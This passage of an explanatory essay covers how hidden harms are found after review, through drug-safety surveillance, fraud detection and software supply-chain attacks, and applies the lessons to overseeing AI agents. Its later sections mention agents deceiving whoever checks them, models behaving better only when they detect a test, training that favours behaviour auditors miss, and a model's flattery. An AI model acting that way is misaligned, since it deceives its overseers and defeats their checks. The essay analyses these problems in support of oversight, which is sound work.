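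Publicity can greatly increase the number of adverse reaction reports. In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that adverse reaction reports averaged 6 a month before any press coverage and 79 a month while television news was covering the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

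MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice or experience more of them. They are probably right about much of the rise, since New Zealand's regulator maintained that the drugs were pharmaceutically identical. But a count of reports can't separate new symptoms from old ones that patients had started to blame on the drug, or from real reactions they had not reported before. Whatever their cause, the extra reports have a large statistical effect. If a news story raised the liver failure reports in the invented example from 20 to 200 and changed nothing else, the PRR would rise from 4 to 34.

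Some signals turn out to be false. An early analysis found more reports than expected of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins for high cholesterol. An FDA investigation and later studies found no increased risk. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and another from diabetes treatment. A class of diabetes drugs seemed to damage the kidneys when compared with all other drugs, but not when compared with other diabetes drugs. The first comparison was unfair because diabetes itself harms the kidneys. Hammad and colleagues work for the drug company Takeda, so they have an interest in fewer alarms, and they want limits on which signals researchers publish. Fusaroli and colleagues, mostly academics, share at least part of the concern and cite an estimate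 that more than 66% of published disproportionality analyses overstate their findings, for instance by claiming a cause or giving advice to doctors.

The main limitation of voluntary reporting is that someone has to suspect the drug before they report it. A doctor will probably suspect a new drug if a young patient's skin detaches a week after the first dose, but if a 70-year-old taking the same drug has a heart attack, the doctor will think of age, smoking and cholesterol. Voluntary reporting therefore works best for rare, dramatic reactions and can miss a drug that raises the rate of a common condition, even if that drug harms far more people.

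### Watching the records as they arrive

In active surveillance, researchers check for harms even when no one suspects a drug. They choose an outcome in advance, such as heart attacks, and use insurance claims or hospital records to count how many occur among people who have recently started a drug or received a vaccine. They compare this count with the number expected from the usual rate among similar people. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health plans, has done this since 2005, often every week.

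Testing safety data repeatedly as they accumulate makes false alarms more likely. If a product is harmless, ten tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and with enough tests a false alarm becomes almost certain. Testing only once, after all the data are in, would avoid this increase, but if the product is harmful, people would go on being harmed in the meantime.

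The standard solution is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set it out as follows. Let μ be the number of events expected so far if the product is harmless, and c the number observed. If the product multiplies the risk by RR, the observed count is more probable than it would be for a harmless product by a factor of

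e^((1 − RR)μ) × RR^c

An older test from the 1940s required researchers to pick a value of RR in advance, and a bad choice could delay the alarm. MaxSPRT uses whichever value fits the data best, which is c/μ. Putting that into the formula and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

When c is no greater than μ, the LLR is set to zero, because the test detects only increased risk. Before surveillance starts, the researchers decide how long it will last and calculate a critical value that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often they check the data. They declare a signal as soon as the LLR reaches that value. If surveillance is to end when the expected count reaches 10, the critical value is 3.47.

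For example, suppose researchers expect one heart attack a month among the users of a new drug and plan to watch for ten months.

| Month | Expected so far (μ) | Observed so far (c) | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 4.42 |

The signal comes in month five, halfway through the planned period. A single test planned for month three would have been significant, because seven or more cases would occur only about 3% of the time if the true average were three. The protection against false alarms therefore delays the signal by two months, during which six more people have heart attacks, compared with the two who normally would.

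Smaller risks take longer to detect and can be missed altogether. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that this ten-event plan would detect a tripled risk 99% of the time, a doubled risk 69% of the time and a 50% increase only 28% of the time. Raising the limit from 10 expected events to 50 would increase the chance of detecting a 50% increase to 80%. They point out that a longer limit costs little once a system is running, unlike in a clinical trial, but the extra evidence comes from people who have fallen ill.

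*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested MaxSPRT on old records from nine US health plans. The researchers chose five pairs of a drug and a harm it was known to cause, and replayed the data as though they were arriving for the first time. MaxSPRT gave a signal for four of the five pairs, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and no signal for two other pairs with no known link. Those times compare well with the median of four years before the first report of a reaction to a drug launched after 1960. But the test was easier than real surveillance because the researchers knew which harm to look for. Two pairs with no known link are also too few to show how often the method raises false alarms.

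A larger replay used South Korea's vaccination and insurance records, which cover almost the whole population. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran monthly tests on data from more than 43 million people. The tests would have flagged anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, at the end of April 2021 and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, at the end of September, both before the Korean authorities acted. They flagged neither heart attacks nor a bowel condition included as a check because nobody thinks vaccines cause it. Here too, the researchers chose the outcomes after experts had identified the real risks.

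Active surveillance can also clear a product. In 2005 voluntary reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, increased after the launch of a meningitis vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink found no link, and vaccination continued. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* and review 18 more recent studies, all of vaccines. They found no studies of other medicines, partly because they searched for vaccine studies.

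Gandhi and colleagues give two convincing reasons why vaccines suit the method. Reactions to a vaccine usually begin within days or weeks, so researchers know when to look, and a national campaign exposes millions of people within months. The method suits other medicines less well because people take them on and off for years, and kidney failure or cancer may appear long after the first dose. Gandhi and colleagues work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, but this limitation doesn't make the company look better.

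### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999, and the evidence that it caused heart attacks began to accumulate the following year. Its maker, Merck, had developed it to relieve pain as well as older drugs did, but with fewer stomach ulcers. In a trial called VIGOR, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. The group on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. In total, 1.1% of the Vioxx group and 0.5% of the naproxen group had a heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004).

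The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so the higher rate of heart attacks among patients on Vioxx had two possible explanations. Vioxx might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them. The second explanation had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But Vioxx could also plausibly cause harm, because it suppresses a substance that widens blood vessels without suppressing one that promotes clotting. Regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted the explanation that naproxen prevented heart attacks.

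Simple arithmetic shows how much that explanation required:

risk on Vioxx / risk on neither drug = (risk on Vioxx / risk on naproxen) × (risk on naproxen / risk on neither drug)

If Vioxx were harmless, the left side would be 1. The first ratio on the right was about 5, so the second would have to be one-fifth, which means naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled the observational studies of naproxen and found that it prevented about 14%, or 25% at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. With a 14% reduction, Vioxx would still have raised the risk more than fourfold. VIGOR's ratio was uncertain because it rested on few heart attacks, and much of the evidence on naproxen appeared only after 2000. Even so, an 80% reduction would have made naproxen one of the most effective heart drugs ever found, and that should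 have prompted a direct test.

In the same analysis, researchers pooled the randomized trials of Vioxx in date order to see when the danger could have become clear. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. Patients on Vioxx had 2.30 times the risk of heart attack of patients in the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.33. A year later, the relative risk was 2.24. The researchers found little evidence that it depended on whether Vioxx was compared with a placebo, naproxen or another painkiller, though with only 52 heart attacks they could have detected only a very large difference. They concluded that Vioxx should have left the market several years earlier.

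The cumulative analysis calls for some caution because it was done after the withdrawal, when the outcome was known. It also involves repeated looks at the data, which the usual confidence interval doesn't account for. But the trials were on record at the time, and combining them required no hindsight. Doctors could not have recognized the danger in 1999, but by 2001 Merck and the regulators had the evidence to do so, and apparently nobody was combining it as it came in.

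The FDA changed Vioxx's label in 2002 to mention the cardiovascular risk. Sales continued, and on 7 September 2004 Merck wrote to reassure Australian doctors that the drug was safe for the heart. About three weeks later, the company withdrew it worldwide. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of 2,600 people testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. Heart attacks or strokes affected 3.5% of people on Vioxx and 1.9% of those on a placebo, or 16 more in every 1,000 patients treated for up to three years. Because the comparison group did not take naproxen, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference.

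In 2005 David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. They multiplied the increase in risk found in trials by the usual rate of heart disease and the amount of Vioxx that Americans had taken. The estimate is a projection, since nobody could tell which patients' heart attacks the drug had caused.

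In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) examined whether surveillance could have caught the harm from Vioxx sooner. They applied a method that factories use to detect drift in a production line to past records from two Boston hospitals. The method adds up each month's departure from the normal rate and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The total for heart attack admissions first passed the limit in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx came on the market. It stayed above the limit for 48 months from November 2000, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal.

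The timing is striking, but Vioxx can't account for the whole rise. Admissions were 18.5% higher while it was on sale. A drug that doubles the risk would produce that increase only if nearly a fifth of the people at risk of a heart attack were taking it. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for Vioxx and its rival Celebrex combined in 2001. If each lasted a month, only about 4 million people were taking either drug at any one time, so something else must have raised admissions at these hospitals too. Brownstein and colleagues present their method as a way to support an existing suspicion, and that seems the right use for it. When VIGOR was published in November 2000, a rising count of heart attacks would have been a reason to doubt that naproxen fully explained the trial's heart attack results.

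### DES and the daughters

Vioxx harmed patients within months or a few years. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, harmed people who had not been born when their mothers took it. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and continued after a large trial in 1953 found that it didn't work. Several million women took it. Most had apparently healthy babies, so neither the mother nor the doctor had anything to report.

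In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw a few women aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at that age. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer compared eight patients with 32 healthy women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. They asked the mothers about smoking, X-rays, illnesses and medicines. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. The researchers published this in April 1971, and in November the FDA advised doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

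Eight cases were enough because the cancer was so rare. Later studies estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for women exposed before birth. If DES had instead raised lifetime breast cancer risk by the same amount, from about 12% to 12.1%, no doctor would have noticed an unusual cluster. By the sample-size formula, a study would have needed about 1.7 million women in each group to detect the change.

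DES also caused much more common harms, which researchers took longer to establish. In 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues estimated that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by the age of 45, compared with about 16% of other women. By these figures, DES left more than 150 women infertile for each one who developed the rare cancer. But infertility has many causes, and a doctor treating it in 1970 had little reason to ask what a patient's mother had taken in 1950. Researchers found the more common harms largely because the cancer had already led them to DES, so they knew whom to study.

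No routine surveillance method would have worked much better. A sequential test counts cases over a defined period, and nobody would have set that period at 20 years. The records would also have had to link a mother's prescription to her child's illness. Herbst and his colleagues relied on mothers' memories and old obstetric files, and many such files no longer exist a generation later.

### What drug safety depends on

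All of these methods require records of who took what, and when. Prescriptions and vaccination registers supply these almost as a by-product, because pharmacies and insurers need the information for payment. Many uses of AI leave no comparable record. Without such records, the conclusions weaken quickly. Brownstein and colleagues did not know which of the Boston patients had taken Vioxx, so they had to compare local admissions with national sales.

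Outcomes must also reach the database soon enough to be useful. Insurance claims arrive weeks or months after treatment, so recent months look safer than they were. Jeong and colleagues corrected for this by using earlier years to estimate what share of each month's cases had arrived by the date of each test. Some American studies wait 12 weeks instead. With either method, data on the recent past are incomplete, and a sudden change in how hospitals file claims can hide a real increase in cases or create a false one.

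A suitable comparison is harder to arrange than either kind of record. American researchers developing their vaccine system tested it on an old whooping cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the old vaccine appeared safer. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, this was probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. A critical value does not prevent this kind of mistake. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) treats the two problems in its title separately, because MaxSPRT controls false alarms due to chance and repeated looks, but collecting more data does not remove the bias from a comparison.

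Finally, someone must be able and willing to act on the answer. Of the 462 products in Onakpoya and colleagues' review, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew significantly fewer products than countries elsewhere, and many African countries lack the staff and systems to monitor drugs at all. Patients there could keep taking a drug for years after regulators on another continent had judged it too dangerous to sell.

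## How financial fraud is found after it has passed review

Unlike a drug's side effects, fraud can be adapted to the checks meant to catch it, because people who commit fraud find out what reviewers look for and supply it. For example, an employee who bills the company through an invented supplier also writes the invoices, because the accounts department matches every payment to an invoice. Honest and fraudulent payments then both have matching invoices, so a matching invoice is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is about 1). There are signs of the fraud, such as a supplier's address with no office there, but the papers the reviewer receives don't show them.

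### How long fraud lasts and who finds it

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys investigators about cases they have handled. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment.

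| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

External auditors checked the financial statements of 83% of the victims but were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.1 million for those that ran for more than five years.

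All these figures exclude frauds that nobody has found, some of which may have run for decades. ACFE counted a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible, and it asked each investigator for the largest case they had handled. The survey probably also understates what automated checks achieve, since a program that stops a false payment on the first day leaves little to investigate.

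### The check that nobody made on Madoff's trades

Bernard Madoff's fraud was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantive complaints about his business between June 1992 and December 2008, when he confessed. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, who had just finished investigating the matter, told the US Senate what the agency had done with the complaints (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

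Several of the complaints were detailed. "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", a 2005 complaint that the SEC received in three versions, listed about 30 red flags. Emails that examiners found at another firm in 2004 explained step by step why Madoff could not be trading options as he said. The options exchanges did not handle enough volume, and it was inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of such large trades privately.

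The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, and never verified the trades with an independent party. It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records kept by the Depository Trust Company, which could have shown whether any trading had occurred. They got the records from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In one of two overlapping examinations in 2004 and 2005, examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
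- In the other, an official asked the institution that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades about a particular period. It replied that his account had shown no activity, and the official did not follow this up.
- After the 2005 complaint, investigators asked the dealers' association whether Madoff had held options on a certain date. They learned that he had not, and took no further steps.

A trade record from Madoff would look right whether or not the trade had happened, so it was worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that an investigator asks a clearing institution, which always reports no trades for a firm that invents them but, through clerical errors, also reports none for 1 in 1,000 honest firms. A report of no trades then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of fraud, far more than a close reading of Madoff's own papers could provide.

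Kotz wrote after Madoff confessed, so hindsight may have biased his judgment. But several private firms, which had no power to demand documents, had looked at the same red flags before the confession and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise. The SEC partly ignored and partly misunderstood the warnings it received, since its relatively inexperienced investigators did not grasp the analysis in the 2005 complaint. Its reviews also helped the fraud, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him.

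### Missing prices on NASDAQ

Nobody had to suspect a particular firm to discover how dealers on the NASDAQ stock market were setting prices. In the early 1990s, they quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Each offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the market's best buying and selling prices, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers.

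*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. Without those fractions, the inside spread can't be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 100 shares at that spread paid $12.50 more than at a spread of 12.5 cents. Few people would notice that difference or be able to trace it to a cause.

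No single quote looked wrong. If dealers used all eight fractions equally often, half of their quotes would land on even eighths, so one such quote is only twice as likely from a dealer who avoids odd eighths. Twenty independent quotes, all on even eighths, would be about a million (2²⁰) times as likely from such a dealer. Real quotes are not independent, and people like round numbers, so the true figure would be lower. But Christie and Schultz found that neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain the pattern.

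They concluded that the dealers had an implicit agreement, but many economists doubted this. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, was sceptical that NASDAQ dealers could sustain such an arrangement. Another paper, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, explained the missing fractions without collusion, arguing that they resulted from how brokers sent orders to dealers they preferred.

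The dealers' reaction to publicity made the innocent explanations less convincing. Inside spreads in some of the largest stocks fell by nearly half just after newspapers reported the finding. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft started using odd eighths in unison.

The US Justice Department opened an investigation that summer. Its filing, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), describes more than 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of telephone calls, which some of the firms had taped in the ordinary course of business. According to the filing, traders telephoned colleagues at other firms who had quoted an odd eighth and told them to correct it. The same dealers used odd eighths when they traded with each other on a separate system. Twenty-four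 firms settled the government's case in July 1996 without admitting wrongdoing. They paid nothing, because the law did not let the department recover damages or fines in such a case. Investors had sued separately, and 30 brokerages later agreed to pay $1 billion to settle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *30 Brokerages Agree to Pay $1 Billion to Settle Class-Action Suit*. Like a signal in drug safety, the missing odd eighths justified an investigation but could not establish the cause.

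### Stock options dated with hindsight

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A lower fixed price makes the option more valuable. A company that backdates an option picks a past day when its shares were cheap and writes that date on the grant. A reviewer who looks up the share price for that day will find that it matches the option's price.

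In 1997 the economist David Yermack showed that share prices tended to rise unusually fast after executives received options, and suggested that companies made the grants just before good news. Lie (2005), in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, found that prices also did unusually badly just before the grants. Even the part of the price movement due to the whole market followed this pattern. Executives may know their own company's news in advance, but they can hardly predict the whole market, so Lie suspected that companies had chosen some of the grant dates after the fact.

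A change in the law made it possible to test whether companies were backdating stock option grants or just timing them well. Executives had often been able to wait until after the end of the financial year to report a grant, but from 29 August 2002 they had to report it within two business days. If companies were just good at timing, the stock price pattern around grants should have continued. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, found that the abnormal returns in the weeks before and after a grant had been five to six times larger under the old rules, and that they disappeared for grants reported within one day.

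To estimate how common the practice was, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, compared each share's return in the month after a grant with its return in the month before. They assumed that the later return would be the lower one for half of honest grants and for no manipulated ones. If p is the fraction of grants that companies manipulated, the fraction q with a lower return afterwards is

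q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

An estimated 13.6% of 39,888 stock option grants were manipulated, and an estimated 29.2% of 7,774 firms manipulated at least one grant between 1996 and 2005.

Under the same assumptions, an investigator could infer little from this about any one grant. The share price did better afterwards for 56.8% of grants, but only 24% of those grants were manipulated, so accusing every company with a well-timed grant would be wrong about three times out of four.

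By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews of their option grants or were under government investigation. Suspicion had also come from sources other than statistics. In November 2004, the SEC had begun an inquiry that identified 49 backdated grants at the software company Mercury Interactive, and Forbes reported that the agency had received a tip. The statistics showed the scale of the practice, which no tip about one company could have done.

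### Why card-fraud models learn late

Banks use models to decide which card payments to block, and train them on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Many of the fraud labels arrive only when customers notice a strange charge and dispute it, which can take weeks.

Suppose criminals start a new scheme and make 1,000 fraudulent payments in its first week. Customers dispute 200 of them that week and another 600 over the next two months, and never notice the rest. If the bank retrains its model after one week and treats undisputed payments as legitimate, the model learns from 200 frauds labelled as fraud and 800 labelled as legitimate. Waiting two months would correct most of the labels, but until then the bank would be using a model that had not been trained on the new scheme. The correction for late insurance claims that Korean vaccine researchers used would help the bank estimate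 the total number of frauds, but would not identify the other 800.

When a bank blocks a payment, it usually can't observe whether the customer would have disputed it. If its fraud model wrongly rates a shop as risky, the bank may go on blocking payments there and so never collect the evidence that would correct the model.

A bank can estimate how many of the payments it blocks are honest by letting a small random share of them through. If it allows 100 out of 10,000 and customers dispute 30, the fraud rate among such payments is about 30%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, so about 7,000 of the 10,000 were probably honest. If each fraud costs the bank $50, it loses $1,500 on the test.

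The classifier in the 2017 Atari experiments learned from similarly incomplete labels, which recorded what the overseers had blocked but not what would have happened otherwise. An operator of AI agents can't let 1% of apparently destructive commands run on live systems, but running them on an isolated copy would often show what they do, provided the damage appears quickly.

### Confirmation from an independent source

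The check missing from the Madoff case would also work well for AI agents. If an agent reports that it has paid a bill, the user can look at the bank's record. If it reports that its code passed every test, a separate program can run the tests again. The agent must not be able to alter the record or choose what the checker sees. A user who asks the agent to summarize the bank's record is relying on the party being checked for the evidence, which is the mistake the SEC's examiners made in 1992.

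Anyone who would benefit from changing a date also needs to be unable to change it. In the options study, prompt reporting left companies little room to pick a convenient day. An AI system's logs would have similar protection if a separate system recorded each action as it happened.

Confirmation works only for claims that somebody else can check. No bank or clearing house can confirm that a chatbot gave good advice, and a program can pass its tests and still contain hidden code. Someone must also act on a surprising answer. The SEC had two replies that contradicted Madoff's account and didn't act on them.

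### Separation of duties

Companies often divide a payment into steps so that no single employee can add a supplier, approve its invoice and send the money. The arithmetic is attractive if the people involved make their mistakes independently. When each of two reviewers misses 10% of false invoices, only 1% get past both. More generally, if each misses a fraction m and their misses have correlation r, the fraction that gets past both is

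m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 10% of fraudulent invoices (m) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, then 5.5% of those invoices get past both. If the reviewers always miss the same invoices, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Collusion removes the protection. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. Larger opportunities for fraud may also attract more people, however.

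An AI company that asks one copy of a model to review another's work should expect the two to make many of the same mistakes, because they have the same training and probably the same blind spots. A model from another developer may help more. Dividing permissions is more dependable, since it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. An agent that can draft a payment but has no access to the bank account cannot send the money itself. It could still deceive the person who does have access, so that person also needs an independent source of information about the payment.

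### Protected tips

Known frauds are most often discovered through tips, probably because colleagues, customers and suppliers see things that never appear in the accounts. Employees supplied 55% of the tips in the ACFE survey. The person who reports takes most of the risk, while the employer or its customers get most of the benefit. An employee who thinks speaking up carries a 10% chance of losing a $60,000 salary faces an expected cost of $6,000. Anonymous channels and rules against retaliation reduce that cost, and rewards can offset it.

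Companies with a hotline detected frauds after a median of 12 months, compared with 17 months at companies without one. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the hotline may not explain the whole gap. Employees were roughly 1.2 times as likely to submit a useful tip if their employer provided fraud training. ACFE claims they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of employee tipsters worked for such an employer, but this ignores the fact that 67% of all the victim organizations provided training.

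For AI, the most useful tipsters are probably employees of the companies that build and operate the systems, because they can see test results and internal debates that outsiders can't. OpenAI's staff reportedly discussed GPT-4o's flattery before its release, and a protected route to someone outside the product team might have given their concern more weight. Tips, like voluntary reports about drugs, are less useful for harms that are spread thinly or visible only in statistics. They also achieve little unless someone investigates them, as the six complaints the SEC received about Madoff show.

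### Random audits

An auditor who picks a few cases at random can examine them far more thoroughly than any reviewer could examine every case. In the ACFE survey, frauds at organizations that used surprise audits lasted a median of 8 months and caused a median loss of $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 at organizations that did not. Only 44% of the organizations used surprise audits. As with hotlines, the link between these audits and shorter, smaller frauds is a correlation.

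Random audits can also discourage fraud before it starts. Suppose a fraud brings a gain of g if it succeeds. With probability p, an audit catches the fraudster, who then loses the gain and pays a penalty of F. The expected result for the fraudster is

(1 − p) × g − p × F

Fraud doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means

p > g / (g + F)

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 900, audits must catch more than 100/1,000, or 10%, of frauds. If auditors recognize only half of the frauds they examine, they need to examine more than 20% of cases. If the fraudster expects to escape the penalty half the time when caught, the expected penalty falls to 450 and the share of frauds that audits must catch rises to about 18%.

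In practice, penalties are far from certain. Victims in the ACFE survey referred only 54% of cases to law enforcement. Owners and executives received no internal punishment in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for ordinary employees, even though the median fraud by owners and executives was more than nine times as large. Larger gains and lower penalties both increase how often audits are needed to deter fraud, so a company should probably audit its executives more often than its junior staff.

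The NASDAQ settlement required random audits of traders' calls. Each firm had to record and listen to 3.5% of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week. Traders knew about the system but not when it was running. With a 3.5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be nearly 28 times the gain to deter a single illegal call. But the dealers' arrangement had depended on frequent calls, and a trader who made 50 of them at different times would have an 83% chance of being recorded at least once.

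### Audits of a system that has nothing to lose

Audits can detect concealed harm by AI systems much as they detect fraud. Suppose 1 in 500 of an agent's sessions contains a concealed harm that experts would recognize after several hours' work. Reviewing all 100,000 sessions would be impractical, but reviewing a random 2% would turn up about four cases. Because the sample is random, it would also give a fair estimate of the total number of cases, which tips can't do.

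Deterrence doesn't transfer to AI as easily, because it depends on an actor knowing about the penalty and changing course to avoid a loss. An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Developers can penalize bad behaviour during training, but this changes the system after it has acted, and can favour whatever behaviour the auditors miss, as happened with the classifier in Road Runner.

Some AI systems may behave better when their instructions mention audits, but an operator would have to test this, and the improvement might last only while a system detects signs that it will be checked. When auditors choose records of ordinary work at random, the system has no sign that it is being tested, unlike in the fairness audit that Vohra and Ravikiran's models detected.

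Penalties are better aimed at the people and companies who decide how to build and use AI, since they have something to lose. If a company saves $1 million by skipping a safety test and the penalty is $9 million, inspectors must catch more than 10% of skipped tests to make skipping unprofitable.

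## How software supply chains handle code that looks safe

A tampered software update can fool thousands of organizations in the same week, because they all install the same file. Most programs contain components that other people wrote, built and distributed. If a program uses 20 outside components and each of those uses five more, it may depend on 120 pieces of software, mostly written by people its developers have never met. The person who approves an update usually sees only a version number and a short list of changes.

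Many software components are open source, so anyone can read the code that programmers wrote. But before a computer runs that code, a build turns it into machine code, which hardly anyone reads. An attacker can tamper with the source code or with the build.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 its customers received updates in which attackers had hidden a backdoor, a secret way into a computer. The US government has attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

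According to SolarWinds, the attackers broke into the system that builds Orion and added their code there, after a trial run in October 2019. They left the stored source code unchanged. The security firm CrowdStrike told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the change came immediately before the build, so an employee who read every line of the stored source would not have seen the malicious code. SolarWinds then signed the finished update as usual. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) explain in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that the backdoor also stayed inactive for up to two weeks at first. A careful customer could have checked the signature, tested the update on a spare machine for several days and found nothing wrong.

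The first tampered updates came out in March 2020, and about eight months passed before anyone noticed an intrusion. In late November the security company FireEye looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, so the alert was weak evidence of an intrusion, but following it up took little effort. The investigation eventually led to Orion.

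Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a tampered update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), a summary by the US Congress's auditors. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through the update's backdoor. Some customers never installed the update, others ran it on machines without internet access, and the attackers seem to have been interested in only a few of the rest. The company has an obvious reason to prefer a low figure, though it says government estimates are consistent with its own.

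### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, while several other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin made Jia Tan a maintainer, and in late February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that affected a program administrators use to log in to remote computers.

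Andres Freund, an engineer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on his test system were using too much processor time. A refused login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He published the explanation in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March, about five weeks after the backdoored version was released. There is no reliable count of affected machines, but the number was probably small because most of the Linux distributions that had adopted that version had put it only in pre-release editions.

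Most of the backdoor was in the project's public files, disguised as test data. The part that activated it appeared only in the packaged release that distributions download. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that someone who looked through the public repository would have found nothing wrong. Jia Tan had earned the trust that reviewers normally rely on. A faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

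### Two hours on npm

A more recent attack required far less patience. In September 2025 Josh Junon, who maintained several small but very popular JavaScript packages, received an email that appeared to come from npm, the registry that distributes them, asking him to renew his login security. He later confirmed that he had fallen for it. The attacker used his account to publish new versions of 18 packages, with added code that tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Together, the packages had more than two billion downloads a week.

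Other developers reported the problem quickly, and most of the bad versions were gone in about two hours. The download figure measures the packages' normal popularity, and far fewer people installed a bad version. Still, an automated system that fetched the newest version during those two hours could have installed a bad one without anyone deciding to.

### Thompson's compiler

Suppose a reviewer could read all the source code and trusted everyone who wrote it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that this still would not be enough. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* deals with compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually build each new version of it with the previous one. Thompson's argument runs roughly as follows:

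1. Someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it builds the login program. The login program's source looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
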